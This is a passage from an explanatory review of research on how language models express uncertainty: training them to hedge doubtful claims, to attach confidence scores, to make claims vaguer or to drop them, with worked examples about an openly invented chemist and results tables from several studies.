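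One test question was what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns. The correct answer is the silencer. A version of the model trained only for accuracy answered the Maxim machine gun, without a hedge. The version trained on forecasts gave the Maxim gun a 50% chance, the silencer 25% and the machine gun 25%. Its top answer was still wrong, but a reader would have seen that the silencer was a possibility.

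Band and colleagues also tested the trivia paragraphs on people, whom they told to ignore what they already knew. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the readers' confidence and how often they were right. It was 0.404 for the accuracy-only model, 0.163 after step 3 and 0.116 after step 4. Readers were right about equally often in all three cases, between 57% and 60% of the time. For the accuracy-only model, 0.404 is also exactly the share of readers' answers that were wrong, as one would expect if readers took its paragraphs as completely certain.

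In this test, each reader answered a question about the paragraph's main subject. The reward in step 4 works the same way, so it gives the model no direct feedback on the paragraph's other claims. Another test covered all the claims in biographies of 500 people. Claude 2 split the biographies into claims, checked them against Wikipedia passages and converted each claim's wording into a probability.

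| Model | Claims that were correct | Calibration error | Error if every claim sounded certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, trained only for accuracy | 39.9% | 0.601 | 0.601 |
| Llama 2 7B, after step 3 | 44.5% | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| Llama 2 7B, after step 4 | 46.8% | 0.266 | 0.532 |
| GPT-4 | 71.8% | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| GPT-4, asked to give probabilities | 76.0% | 0.210 | 0.240 |

The last column is the share of wrong claims. It shows that the fully trained Llama's confidence statements halved its calibration error, while GPT-4's reduced its calibration error by only about an eighth. GPT-4 had the lowest calibration error in the table mainly because it made fewer wrong claims.

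These numbers don't show whether the hedges are on the right claims, since marking every claim "47% likely" would have scored even better. Band and colleagues recognised this problem and plotted accuracy against confidence. On the trivia questions, the model used a wide range of confidence levels, and its accuracy rose with its confidence. It also attached a statement of confidence to nearly everything. In a seven-sentence paragraph about tanagers, a family of birds, every sentence has at least one, from "I am certain" to "I am 50% sure". Readers have to compare the levels to find the uncertain claims, since the presence of a hedge doesn't set them apart.

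### Turning false claims into hedges

In LoGU, Yang and colleagues use the truth of each claim from the start to decide where hedges belong. The model they want to train, such as Mistral-7B, writes an answer, and GPT-4o splits it into claims and checks them. GPT-4o then writes two altered versions of the answer. In the good version, it replaces false claims with hedges, so "born on August 15, 1974" becomes "I am not sure when she was born". In the bad version, it hedges the true claims and states the false ones plainly.

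Training has two stages. First, the model is trained to imitate the good versions, which gets it to hedge at all. Second, direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The good version ranks above the original answer, which ranks above the bad version. This second stage is meant to discourage hedges on facts the model gets right.

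Yang and colleagues limited hedges to 20% of the claims in each altered version because they worried that too many would make the text hard to read. A large side effect is that false claims not chosen for hedging disappear from the good version, which consists of the true claims and the hedged false ones. The table shows the results of their formulas for a biography with Mistral-7B's average numbers of true and false claims before training.

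| Version | True, plain | True, hedged | False, plain | False, hedged | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 17.7 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 | 23.5 false |
| Original | 17.7 | 0 | 27.9 | 0 | none |
| Bad | 0 | 7.0 | 27.9 | 0 | 10.7 true |

The good version of such a biography hedges roughly one in six false claims and omits the other false claims. The model therefore learns to leave out doubtful claims at least as much as to hedge them. The preference stage also teaches both, because the good version differs from the others in content as well as in where it hedges.

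An experiment with the second stage alone supports this reading. Mistral's unhedged claims in biographies were correct slightly more often than with both stages (69% against 65%), but its hedge precision was lower (77% against 81%). Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern. Preference training on these texts seems quite effective at removing errors even when it does little to improve the hedges.

The rewriting can also produce odd training texts because it treats each claim separately. One example about Queen Suthida of Thailand reports that she received the title of Queen Consort, then adds, "I do not know what her specific royal title is".

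### Where the false claims went

After both training stages, Mistral-7B's answers contained far fewer unhedged false claims, but most of the drop did not come from adding hedges. The counts below are averages per answer. WildHallu is a set of questions about people and things mentioned in real chatbot conversations.

| Question set | True claims, before → after | False unhedged claims, before → after | Hedges after training |
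|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 |
| WildHallu | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 |

In the biographies, training removed 21.4 false claims and added 6.3 hedges. Even if every hedge had replaced a false claim, 15 of the false claims, or 70%, would have been removed with no hedge in their place. The model also stated 5.4 fewer true claims. Readers of the trained model's biographies see far fewer errors, but they usually get no sign of what the model didn't know.

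The trade-off is worse on LongFact, where Mistral made few errors to begin with. Training removed 2.5 false claims and 6.6 true ones per answer, and it added 5.4 hedges. By LoGU's test, only 55% of those hedges were on facts the model could not supply when asked directly. The result on WildHallu falls in between. Training added about as many hedges as it removed false claims, and it slightly reduced the number of true claims.

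Training raised hedge precision on all three sets compared with simply asking the untrained model to express uncertainty. Dividing hedge precision by the share of false claims in the original answers gives a rough lift. This lift stayed at about 1.3 for the biographies, but rose from 2.2 to about 4 on LongFact and from 1.7 to 2.2 on WildHallu. So the trained model was better at choosing which claims to hedge, mainly on questions where most of its claims were right.

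Yang and colleagues compared this with a method that needs no training. They ranked the claims in Mistral's finished answers by semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among samples, and had GPT-4 add hedges to the most doubtful 10%. In the paper's figures, the trained model did better on every measure except hedge precision in biographies, which was 81% with training and 83% with semantic entropy. The paper nonetheless reports that the trained model did better on every measure. On LongFact, hedge precision was 55% with training and 36% with semantic entropy. The trained model's advantage in accuracy is harder to interpret, because a method limited to hedging 10% of the claims can't do much about biographies in which 61% are false.

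### The test with a fixed list of facts

UNCLE tests hedge placement better than LoGU because it uses a fixed list of facts, whereas a model can improve its LoGU scores by saying less. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on long answers using LoGU's method, on short answers to single questions, and on a mixture with 70% long answers. They kept the training sets the same size and used UNCLE only for testing. The false-hedge rates below come from the formulas given earlier, and the other figures are from the paper.

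| Model and training | Unknown facts hedged | Known facts hedged | Known facts stated correctly without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, instruction only | 1.1% | 1.0% | 82% |
| Llama-3-8B, short answers | 13% | 9% | 74% |
| Llama-3-8B, mixture | 34% | 17% | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B, long answers | 41% | 17% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction only | 2.2% | 1.8% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B, short answers | 11% | 7–9% | 80% |
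| Mistral-7B, mixture | 43% | 25% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B, long answers | 38% | 18% | 62% |

After training on long answers, both models hedged unknown facts more than twice as often as known ones. Before training, they hedged the two almost equally often. For Llama, hedge precision rose to 60%, a lift of about 1.5, and the AUROC of its hedges rose from 0.50 to about 0.62.

With ten examples in the prompt, Llama had reached a slightly higher precision of 64%, but a coverage of only 12.5%. Training mainly made the model hedge more often while keeping most of that precision. Although the tests differ, the result is also fairly close to what Obeso and colleagues achieved with token probabilities, which suggests that training got the model to express a good part of the available uncertainty signal in its wording.

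The cost becomes clearer in a count of what happens to 1,000 facts in Llama's long answers, again calculated from the published scores.

| Outcome | Instruction only | Trained on long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Known, stated correctly without a hedge | 502 | 354 |
| Known, hedged | 6 | 106 |
| Known, wrong or missing without a hedge | 107 | 155 |
| Unknown, hedged | 4 | 157 |
| Unknown, stated correctly without a hedge | 72 | 25 |
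| Unknown, wrong or missing without a hedge | 309 | 203 |

After training, the model hedged 153 more unknown facts but correctly stated 148 fewer known ones. Expression Accuracy, which counts both kinds of success, therefore hardly changed, from 50.7% to 51.1%. Whether the trained model is better depends on how much a reader values a warning compared with a plain correct statement. For example, a doctor may well value the warnings more than someone reading about a film does.

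False hedges account for about two thirds of the loss of known facts. The rest became wrong or missing facts, a category that grew from 107 to 155. As a result, the share of unhedged facts that were correct fell from 58% to 51.5%, although the same kind of training had raised it sharply in LoGU's biographies. Omissions may explain the contradiction, because LoGU doesn't penalise a claim that the model never makes, whereas UNCLE scores a missing fact as incorrect. A model that has learned to drop doubtful details would therefore look more accurate on LoGU and less accurate on UNCLE. This is a guess, since the published scores do not separate omissions from false statements.

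### Why short answers were poor training for long ones

Training on short answers taught Llama-3-8B to hedge in short answers, where it hedged 39% of the facts it didn't know and about 15% of those it knew. In long answers, it hedged only 13% and 9%, respectively. The model had learned to detect some of the gaps in its knowledge, but it mostly left them unhedged in long answers.

Training on long answers carried over much better to single questions. Llama then hedged 71% of the unknown facts, but also about 37% of the known ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that handling a single fact is easy for a model trained to handle several uncertain facts at once. Short-answer training may also carry over poorly because it includes no paragraphs in which one clause is hedged and the next isn't, so the model has no such pattern to learn from.

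No training mixture of long and short answers gave the best results on both. For Mistral, raising the share of long answers from 10% to 90% lowered Expression Accuracy on short answers by about 8%. On long answers, the score first rose and then fell.

Yang and colleagues write that after short-answer training, Llama hedged 40.1% of facts in both the short and the long answer, but their main scores imply that it hedged only about 11% of the facts in long answers. The main scores agree better with the rest of the experiment, and the conclusion about poor transfer depends on them.

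### A confidence score after each sentence

A worded hedge in LoGU is either present or absent. In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. The score is meant to track whether the sentence is true, and they tested the method on texts with many claims, including 183 biographies.

They first fine-tuned each model on answers with suitable scores to teach it the format. They then compared two ways of continuing. One was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same request and training favours those with an above-average reward. If f is the share of truth that a fact-checker assigns to a sentence, and c is the model's stated confidence, both between 0 and 1, the main part of the reward for that sentence is

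f × ln(c) + (1 − f) × ln(1 − c).

For a false sentence (f = 0), a confidence of 0.9 gives a reward of −2.3, and a confidence of 0.2 gives −0.2. This part of the reward therefore penalizes the model little for writing a false sentence if it assigns the sentence low confidence.

The other way was DPO, using pairs of answers that contain exactly the same sentences and differ only in their scores. The better answer has the fact-checker's scores, and the worse one has random wrong scores. This avoids the problem in LoGU's pairs, because the model can't learn to prefer an answer for its content.

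Zhang and colleagues also had the models score fixed texts that they could not change. Any improvement in this test must come from better scores, not from leaving out difficult claims. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on biographies:

| Source of the confidence score | Rank correlation with truth | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the untrained model | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| LUQ, which compares many samples | 0.64 | 0.30 |
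| Fine-tuning on scored answers only | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.66 | 0.07 |

The untrained model's scores were useless for ranking its sentences, but training made them about as good at this as a compute-heavy sampling method. The trained model's scores were also much better calibrated than the sampling method's. In one comparison, the trained model was about 20 times faster than LUQ, because it writes the score along with the text.

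Combining the trained model's scores with LUQ raised the rank correlation by about five percentage points on average, so each contains some information that the other lacks. The trained scores may therefore help catch confident errors, since sampling can't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time. As with other pooled results, some of the ranking may come from differences between biographies of famous and obscure people.

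Fine-tuning on examples alone did not fully teach the model that the scores form a scale. For a correct sentence about King's College, Cambridge, its most likely score was 10, but its second most likely was 0. After reinforcement learning, its four most likely scores were 10, 9, 8 and 7, in that order.

A score for a whole sentence is still too coarse for many errors. "She was born in 1911 in Graz" has the wrong year but the right town. An ideal score would be about 5, which indicates a problem but doesn't identify the year as the error. Sentences in biographies usually make several claims, so this would happen often.

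### Confidence in each claim before the answer is written

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, bring the score down to the single claim. Their method, CURE, has the model think about the request, note its doubts, and list the claims it might make with a probability for each. The model then writes the answer from that list and shows the probabilities beside the claims. It can also drop claims below a chosen probability. Like LoVeC, CURE targets truth, and Liu and Wang tested it on long answers with many claims. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in three stages:

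1. The model learns the format from examples in which supported claims have a probability above 0.8 and unsupported ones a probability near 0. Reinforcement learning then rewards lists that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the model's notes.
2. DPO improves the probabilities. As in LoVeC, the better and the worse text contain the same claims, with corrected probabilities in the better one.
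3. Reinforcement learning improves the claims themselves. Each true claim earns 0.4 and each false one costs 0.6, so a claim is worth including only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. The training updates skip the words and numbers that express confidence, so that this stage does not undo the second.

The last two stages work better separately than together. When Liu and Wang rewarded true claims and accurate probabilities together, about 95% of the model's probabilities ended up above 0.9. As the model made fewer errors, it could get most of the reward by giving every claim a high probability. Rewarding whole answers also gave the model little guidance on individual probabilities, because the difference in reward between answers usually came from the quality of their claims. On FactBench, a set of questions from real use, joint training reached an AUROC of at most 0.62, compared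 with 0.67 for separate stages.

On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 46% to 66% after CURE training. AUROC, which measures how well confidence scores separate right claims from wrong ones, was 0.691 before training and 0.676 after. The earlier figure comes from the untrained model's token probabilities, which readers never see, so CURE made a signal of similar quality visible but did not improve the separation. On FactBench and LongFact, where token probabilities had worked poorly, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.67 and from 0.59 to 0.67, respectively.

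Most of the improvement in biographies came in the second stage. AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.69 and the share of correct claims from 49% to 65%, even though the pairs in that stage differed only in how they expressed confidence. Liu and Wang take this as a sign that learning about uncertainty also helps a model get its facts right. The model may instead have begun to leave out claims once it had marked them as uncertain.

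### Rewriting an answer after it is finished

Hedges can also be changed by rewording a model's answers, without changing the model itself. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) start with a confidence score, based on how confident an answer sounds or on another signal such as its token probabilities. They adjust the score with a curve fitted to answers known to be right or wrong. A program then looks up hedges that convey the adjusted level of confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer to include them.

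This method is meant to match hedges to the truth, but its tests used one confidence level for each response, so they did not test hedges on separate claims in a long text. The questions came from three standard sets, MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA. Calibration improved by up to 58% on questions like those used to fit the curve. The paper also reports gains in "faithfulness", defined as how little the truth would surprise a reader who believed the wording, not as agreement with the model's own confidence.

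The fitted curve can make an overconfident set of answers sound suitably cautious. But it normally keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so a wrong answer that sounded more certain than a right one will still have the higher number after the adjustment. Using the method on a biography would require a separate confidence estimate for each claim, and the placement of the hedges would be only as good as those estimates.

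### Training for the model's own confidence

Some researchers train models to report their own confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. For each question, the model gives ten answers. The confidence in one answer is the share of the others that do not contradict it. A fixed table converts this number into a hedge, such as "possible" for 0.4 to 0.55 and "very likely" for 0.8 to 0.9. The researchers add the hedge to the answer and fine-tune the model on the results, without needing to know which answers are true.

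Eikema and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on short questions, and at least 98% of the answers made only one claim. The models' faithfulness score, cMFG, was 0.52 or 0.53 with an ordinary prompt and 0.55 to 0.59 with a prompt to express uncertainty. After training with hedges woven into the sentence, it was 0.71 to 0.79. They report accuracy for only one model, where it fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

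The improvement is large, but a model that put the same middling hedge on every answer could score about 0.75, so the score alone does not show that the hedges followed the model's confidence. The published examples are more reassuring, since they range from "very likely" for one film's director to "unlikely" for another's. It is still unclear whether a model trained this way would hedge the right claim in a biography. UNCLE's results for short-answer training give some reason for doubt, although that training used a different method.

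*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses a format that suits longer answers. The model gives each sentence a confidence score, and the main reward depends on how closely the scores match the agreement among its samples. Smaller rewards for correct answers and for matching the truth keep the model from becoming less accurate. Another language model then turns the scores into hedges that fit the style of the text.

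The new element is a bonus for self-knowledge. The model predicts what share of its own scores will turn out to be close to its measured confidence. If an answer's scores are better than average, training multiplies that advantage by 1 + Z, where

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

A perfect prediction doubles the advantage. If the model predicts 80% and the actual share is 50%, the advantage is still multiplied by 1.91, so the bonus distinguishes only weakly between good and mediocre predictions. Even so, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues report results up to 63% better than with ordinary reinforcement learning in an evaluation covering ten tasks. That figure does not measure how well the hedges distinguish between claims within a long answer.

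### What training can do about confident errors

The choice of target matters most for errors like Edda Korvin's doctorate, where the model wrongly names the University of Vienna in every sample. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would train the model to write that she "certainly" studied there, and this would be a success by the method's own measure. The model gets her birthplace right in only 55% of its samples, and the hedge listed in the table for that case is "possible".

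LoGU would turn the same claim about Vienna into "I am not sure where she took her doctorate". But nothing in the model's own uncertainty distinguishes this claim from a true one it is equally sure of. The model can only learn a broader rule, such as that its claims about where obscure scientists studied are often wrong. Such a rule would hedge some confident errors, but also some correct claims.

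One of LoGU's experiments suggests that models learn rules of this kind. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on altered versions of Mistral-7B's answers, so the hedges marked Mistral's errors instead of Llama's own. If training worked only by connecting hedges to a model's internal signs of doubt, hedge precision should have fallen sharply. After both stages of training, it was only 2 to 3 percentage points lower than with Llama's own answers. Yang and colleagues cite this loss, which appeared on all three question sets, as evidence that a model should learn from its own mistakes. But because the loss was so small, much of what Llama needed to learn about placing hedges was apparently not specific to Llama, although the two models probably share many gaps, since both know less about obscure subjects.

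## Should a doubtful claim be hedged, made vaguer or left out?

The best treatment depends on whether the reader can check the precise claim and whether a vaguer version would still be useful. In 2026 tests on long answers, which did not include hedging, making doubtful claims vaguer left fewer errors than deleting them when both kept the same amount of information. All three treatments can reduce the number of false statements made without a hedge, but only a hedge shows the reader which claim is doubtful.

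### One date of birth, three treatments

Suppose the biography of Edda Korvin, the invented chemist, gave an exact date: "She was born on 4 May 1911." The true year is 1913. A model that doubts the date has three options:

- "She was probably born on 4 May 1911."
- "She was born in the early 1910s."
- No mention of when she was born.

The hedged version gives the reader a date to look up and a warning about it, but it doesn't show how much of the date is in doubt. In "probably March 10, 1879", the doubtful part could be the day, the month or the year, as *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) points out. The vaguer version avoids that problem and is true here, but the reader can't tell that the model had a specific date, or whether historians know the date. If the answer omits the date, the reader may not notice that anything is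 missing. "I am not sure when she was born" also withholds the date, but it tells the reader that the date is missing.

The biography's other two errors, the doctoral university and the year of the prize, are the same in every version:

| Treatment of the date | Claims without a hedge | False claims among them | Share correct | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated flatly | 10 | 3 | 70% | 0 |
| Hedged | 9 | 2 | 78% | 1 |
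| Made vaguer | 10 | 2 | 80% | 0 |
| Left out | 9 | 2 | 78% | 0 |

The vaguer version scores highest because it replaces a false claim with a true one. If the fact-checker drops the word "probably", the hedged version scores 70%, the same as the original.

If 4 May 1911 had been the right date, the hedge would have counted as a false hedge. Making the date vaguer or leaving it out would have lost a true detail, which would not be included in a plain count of errors.

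### How Selective Abstraction works

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, introduce a method called Selective Abstraction, which makes doubtful claims vaguer after the model has written its answer:

1. The model splits its answer into single claims.
2. It reads the whole list and rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions. Each version must follow logically from the one before. The model then rates these versions too.
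4. The method selects the most specific version with a rating above the threshold. If no version qualifies, it drops the claim.
5. The model writes a new text from the selected claims.

For Korvin's birth date, the ratings might be 40 for "4 May 1911", 65 for "1911", 90 for "the early 1910s" and 99 for "the 20th century". The new text would give it as "the early 1910s" with a threshold of 85, but only as "the 20th century" with a threshold of 95.

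The individual steps seem fairly reliable. Goren and colleagues manually checked 582 steps from one version to the next and found 96% valid. According to model judges, 96% of the selected claims were intact after the final rewriting and 2% were missing. The method is slow, though. In a small test, the average time gpt-oss-120b took to produce a biography rose from 109 to 281 seconds.

### Vaguer claims compared with deleted ones

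To compare the two treatments fairly, Goren and colleagues needed to measure how much information a vaguer claim keeps. They counted how many entries in the Wikidata database fit each claim. If N is the number of people in the database and n the number who fit the claim, its information is

1 − log(n) / log(N).

Of about 12.4 million people, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 for information and "born in England" 0.28, so using the vaguer claim keeps about 70% of that information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

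They then varied the confidence threshold and plotted the share of false claims against the share of information kept. A smaller area under this curve means fewer errors for the same amount of information. The table shows how much smaller the area was with Selective Abstraction than with deletion, on 183 biographies and 76 LongFact questions.

| Model | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 11% |
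| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17% | 14% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 14% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 10% | 10% |
| Average | 21% | 13% |

Some of this advantage may come from the scoring, because the error rate counts every claim equally, however vague. In the Korvin example, the vaguer version has an error rate of 20% and the version without a date has one of 22%, although both contain the same two false claims.

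The ordered series of versions also seems to matter less than the vagueness itself. Letting the model reword each low-confidence claim freely worked nearly as well. Selective Abstraction reduced the area by only a further 7% on biographies and 8% on LongFact. Asking a model to match its level of detail to its uncertainty worked much worse. With the same amount of information kept, its error rate was 12 percentage points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact.

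A biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b shows the benefits and limits of making claims vaguer. The original said he was born on 4 August 1899 in St. Paul, Minnesota, but he was born on 7 July 1899 in New York. At a threshold of 75, the date became "the 1890s", which is correct, but St. Paul remained, as did an exact date of death in 1993, ten years too late. At a threshold of 98, one of the remaining sentences was "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." The share of false claims had fallen from 70% to 17%, but only 18% of the information was left.

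Like hedging, making a claim vaguer can't fix errors that the model is confident about. At a threshold of 99, Qwen3-4B's biography of the American football player Darrius Heyward-Bey gave his birthplace only as the United States, but listed him without qualification as the 14th player chosen in the 2009 draft, when he was the seventh. A precise number may look especially trustworthy in such a cautious text.

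Goren and colleagues also had three model judges compare 100 pairs of original and vaguer answers for usefulness, considering both accuracy and detail. A majority of the judges preferred the vaguer answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. Among the 20 pairs from GPT-5.2, however, the original won 12 and the vaguer answer 3. In many of those 12, the two answers were about equally correct and the original had more detail. The sample is small, but it suggests that making answers vaguer is less worthwhile for models that make fewer errors.

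### Rewriting claims to meet a chosen error rate

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses conformal prediction to decide which claims to delete from an answer. This statistical method uses cases with known answers to choose a threshold for new ones. Suppose people have checked 99 answers. For each one, the researchers find the lowest confidence threshold at which deleting every claim below it leaves only correct claims. They sort the thresholds from lowest to highest and take the 90th. If a new answer is similar to the checked ones, deleting its claims below that threshold gives at least a 90% chance that no errors remain.

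Deletion can also remove a claim that later claims depend on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) selects claims that are coherent together as well as factual. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead draws whole answers from those in which the model has high confidence. It reports more useful results than deletion, especially where claims depend heavily on one another.

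Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), use the same statistical approach to make claims vaguer:

1. A model answers a question 100 times, and the method groups the answers by meaning.
2. Starting with the most common answer, the method adds similar ones step by step, which produces larger and larger sets.
3. GPT-4o writes a claim for each set that covers the answers in it and excludes the others.
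4. Questions with known answers determine how many of the 100 samples a claim must cover to meet the chosen error rate.

Suppose that 40 of the 100 answers give Korvin's birth date as 4 May 1911, 25 give another date in 1911, 20 give a date in 1912 or 1913, and 15 give dates in earlier decades. If the claim must agree with at least 60 answers, it becomes "1911". If it must agree with at least 80, it becomes "the early 1910s".

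The guarantee applies to the average error rate over many questions, not to any single claim. With a target error rate of 30% and a required certainty of 90%, there is at least a 90% chance that the chosen setting has an average error rate of 30% or less on new questions, assuming they are of the same kind as those used for calibration. The error rate for claims about obscure chemists could still be far above 30% if the rate for claims about famous people were lower.

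The guarantee also depends on what counts as an error. Under the grading instructions, "Something" counts as correct when the right answer is "Lion", as does "Somebody wrote it" for the author of *The Great Gatsby*. A model could meet any target with answers this vague. Jiang and colleagues reply that accuracy in their tests stayed close to the guaranteed minimum, which suggests that the claims were not much vaguer than necessary. A separate measure of informativeness also fell gradually as the required coverage rose.

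These tests used short questions. For biographies, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to rewrite single claims directly, which is faster but does not carry the same guarantee. Some of its results are odd. When the model was asked for a version of "Tim Whitnall was born on May 12, 1954" that it could be confident in, the output was that no information about his birth date was available, which is a new claim that could easily be false.

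Goren and colleagues offer a similar way to choose the threshold for Selective Abstraction. In their tests, average error rates came close to the target, but the method controlled errors less well when they calibrated it on LongFact and tested it on biographies. Their proof assumes that claims are interchangeable, which is doubtful for long answers because errors tend to occur together.

### Higher accuracy without better hedges

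An answer can become more accurate without its hedges being any better placed. LoGU's training, for example, removed most false claims from biographies without putting hedges in their place. Vagueness can also raise accuracy. Jiang and colleagues report that a small Llama model became more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, by answering less specifically, not by learning new facts.

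Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a model can become more accurate in an even less useful way, by adding correct facts that have little bearing on the question. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward for the share of claims that were correct, plus a small reward for the number of correct claims. The share rose from 45% to 75%, and the average number of correct claims from 24 to 38. But GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the original model's only 37% of the time, because of the general facts the model had added. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It called him an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for relevance raised the preference rate to 52%, with 67% of claims correct.

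Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, estimated which claims in a set of training answers were unfamiliar to Llama-3.1-8B. Deleting those claims before training made the model more truthful but less helpful. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) also notes that such filtering often makes answers less informative.

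In a second version, Wu and colleagues kept the training answers intact and added a list of the unfamiliar claims at the end. The trained model then wrote full answers followed by its own list of doubtful claims. The researchers scored each list by averaging the share of wrong claims it included and the share of correct claims it left out, which equals AUROC for a yes-or-no signal. The scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.55, so the lists were at best barely better than chance at picking out errors. Even with the best cut-off, the confidence measure behind the training would have reached only about 0.62.

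A model can also make every claim vaguer, just as it can hedge every claim. If it always gave decades instead of exact dates, it would make fewer errors without identifying which dates were doubtful. Ellinger and Groh trained four models to choose how much detail to give about when and where famous people were born and died, then tested whether the models' vagueness varied with the question. The three smaller models scored better than they would have by limiting every answer to the best single level of detail, so their vagueness did depend partly on the question.

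A test can separate these effects only if it uses a fixed list of facts, as UNCLE does, and records whether the answer states each one exactly, vaguely, with a hedge, wrongly or not at all. A single accuracy score cannot distinguish a model that hedges its errors from one that leaves them out.

### When each treatment works best

Ellinger and Groh propose a score that makes the trade-off explicit. A wrong answer costs 1 point and no answer scores 0. A correct exact date earns 1 point, a correct year 0.54 and a correct decade 0.36, based on how far each narrows down a period of 1,000 years. Applied to the 100 sampled answers about Korvin's birth, and assuming that the samples reflect the true odds, the average scores are:

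| Answer | Chance of being right | Average score | Average score if errors cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 1911 | 40% | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1911 | 65% | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| The 1910s | 85% | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| No answer | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The decade is the best answer if errors carry a high penalty, and the exact date is best if there is no penalty. The score has no separate value for a hedge, but a hedge could still help if it made a wrong date less harmful. If a correct date kept its full value when hedged, "probably born on 4 May 1911" would be a better answer than "the 1910s" once the hedge reduced the penalty for an error from 1 point to about 0.4.

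Hedging therefore suits readers who can use a precise lead and check it, such as a genealogist searching birth records. Yona and colleagues describe an appropriately hedged error as "a hypothesis offered for consideration". They also point out that developers are often unwilling to lose the correct answers that strict omission would remove. Hedging is also the natural choice when a claim has no useful vaguer version. If the model doubts whether Korvin won the Halden Prize at all, the reader learns very little from "she received some recognition".

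Vagueness works best for dates, places and quantities, which can be stated more or less precisely, and when the model is confident in a less precise version. It also remains when the claim is copied. Someone who enters Korvin's birth in a database may drop the word "probably", but "early 1910s" is imprecise even without a hedge. The vaguer claim must still be broad enough to cover the doubt. The biography dates Korvin's prize to 1958, but the true year is 1961, so "the 1950s" would also be wrong.

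A doubtful claim is better left out if it is a minor detail that few readers would miss, or if it could do harm even with a hedge. "He was possibly convicted of fraud" can damage an innocent person's reputation, and the vaguer "he had legal trouble" is hardly better. But if the user asked about the detail directly, the model should say it doesn't know.

An answer can also state a vaguer claim and hedge the precise one. In "Born in the early 1910s, possibly on 4 May 1911", the hedge applies only to the exact date, so the reader can rely on the approximate date and check the exact one.

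## Do research reports hedge the claims their sources fail to support?

No published study seems to answer this directly. Audits of research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations, count the statements that the cited pages don't support and rate how confident a whole answer sounds. They don't record whether the hedges fall on the unsupported statements. Related studies from 2026 give reasons to expect a poor match. Models often drop doubts expressed in their sources, and the hedges they add depend heavily on how the user words the request.

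### How searching changes what makes a claim doubtful

When a model writes from memory, a claim is doubtful because the model may not know the fact. In a report based on sources, a claim can also be doubtful because the source is weak, because sources conflict, or because no source makes the claim. Suppose an agent researches Edda Korvin, the invented chemist, and finds an old encyclopedia entry, an obituary and an anonymous blog post:

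| Claim | What the pages say | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in 1911 | The encyclopedia gives 1911, the obituary 1913 | "in 1911 or 1913 (sources disagree)" |
| She took her doctorate in Vienna | Only the encyclopedia mentions it | "according to one encyclopedia" |
| Her coating halved corrosion in copper pipes | Only the blog post reports it | "one unsourced account credits her with..." |
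| Her work changed shipbuilding | No page says so | Leave it out or mark it as a guess |

The doctorate is still wrong, since she studied in Zurich, but a citation check would not catch the error. Searching can also help expose mistakes that the model repeats in every sample. If the agent found Zurich's register of graduates, the error would show up as a conflict between sources.

Agents often handle missing and conflicting evidence badly. *DeepWeb-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 100 research tasks that each asked eight questions about eight companies or similar subjects. One of the eight tested how the agent responds when sources disagree or when no authoritative source gives a figure. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, scored 34% on these questions. Among the weaker models, 38% of errors were "hallucinated precision". The benchmark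 tests whether agents withhold an unsupported number but not whether they hedge it, because any precise value scores zero when no figure is available, whether the agent writes "12%" or "perhaps 12%".

### What the DeepTRACE audit measures

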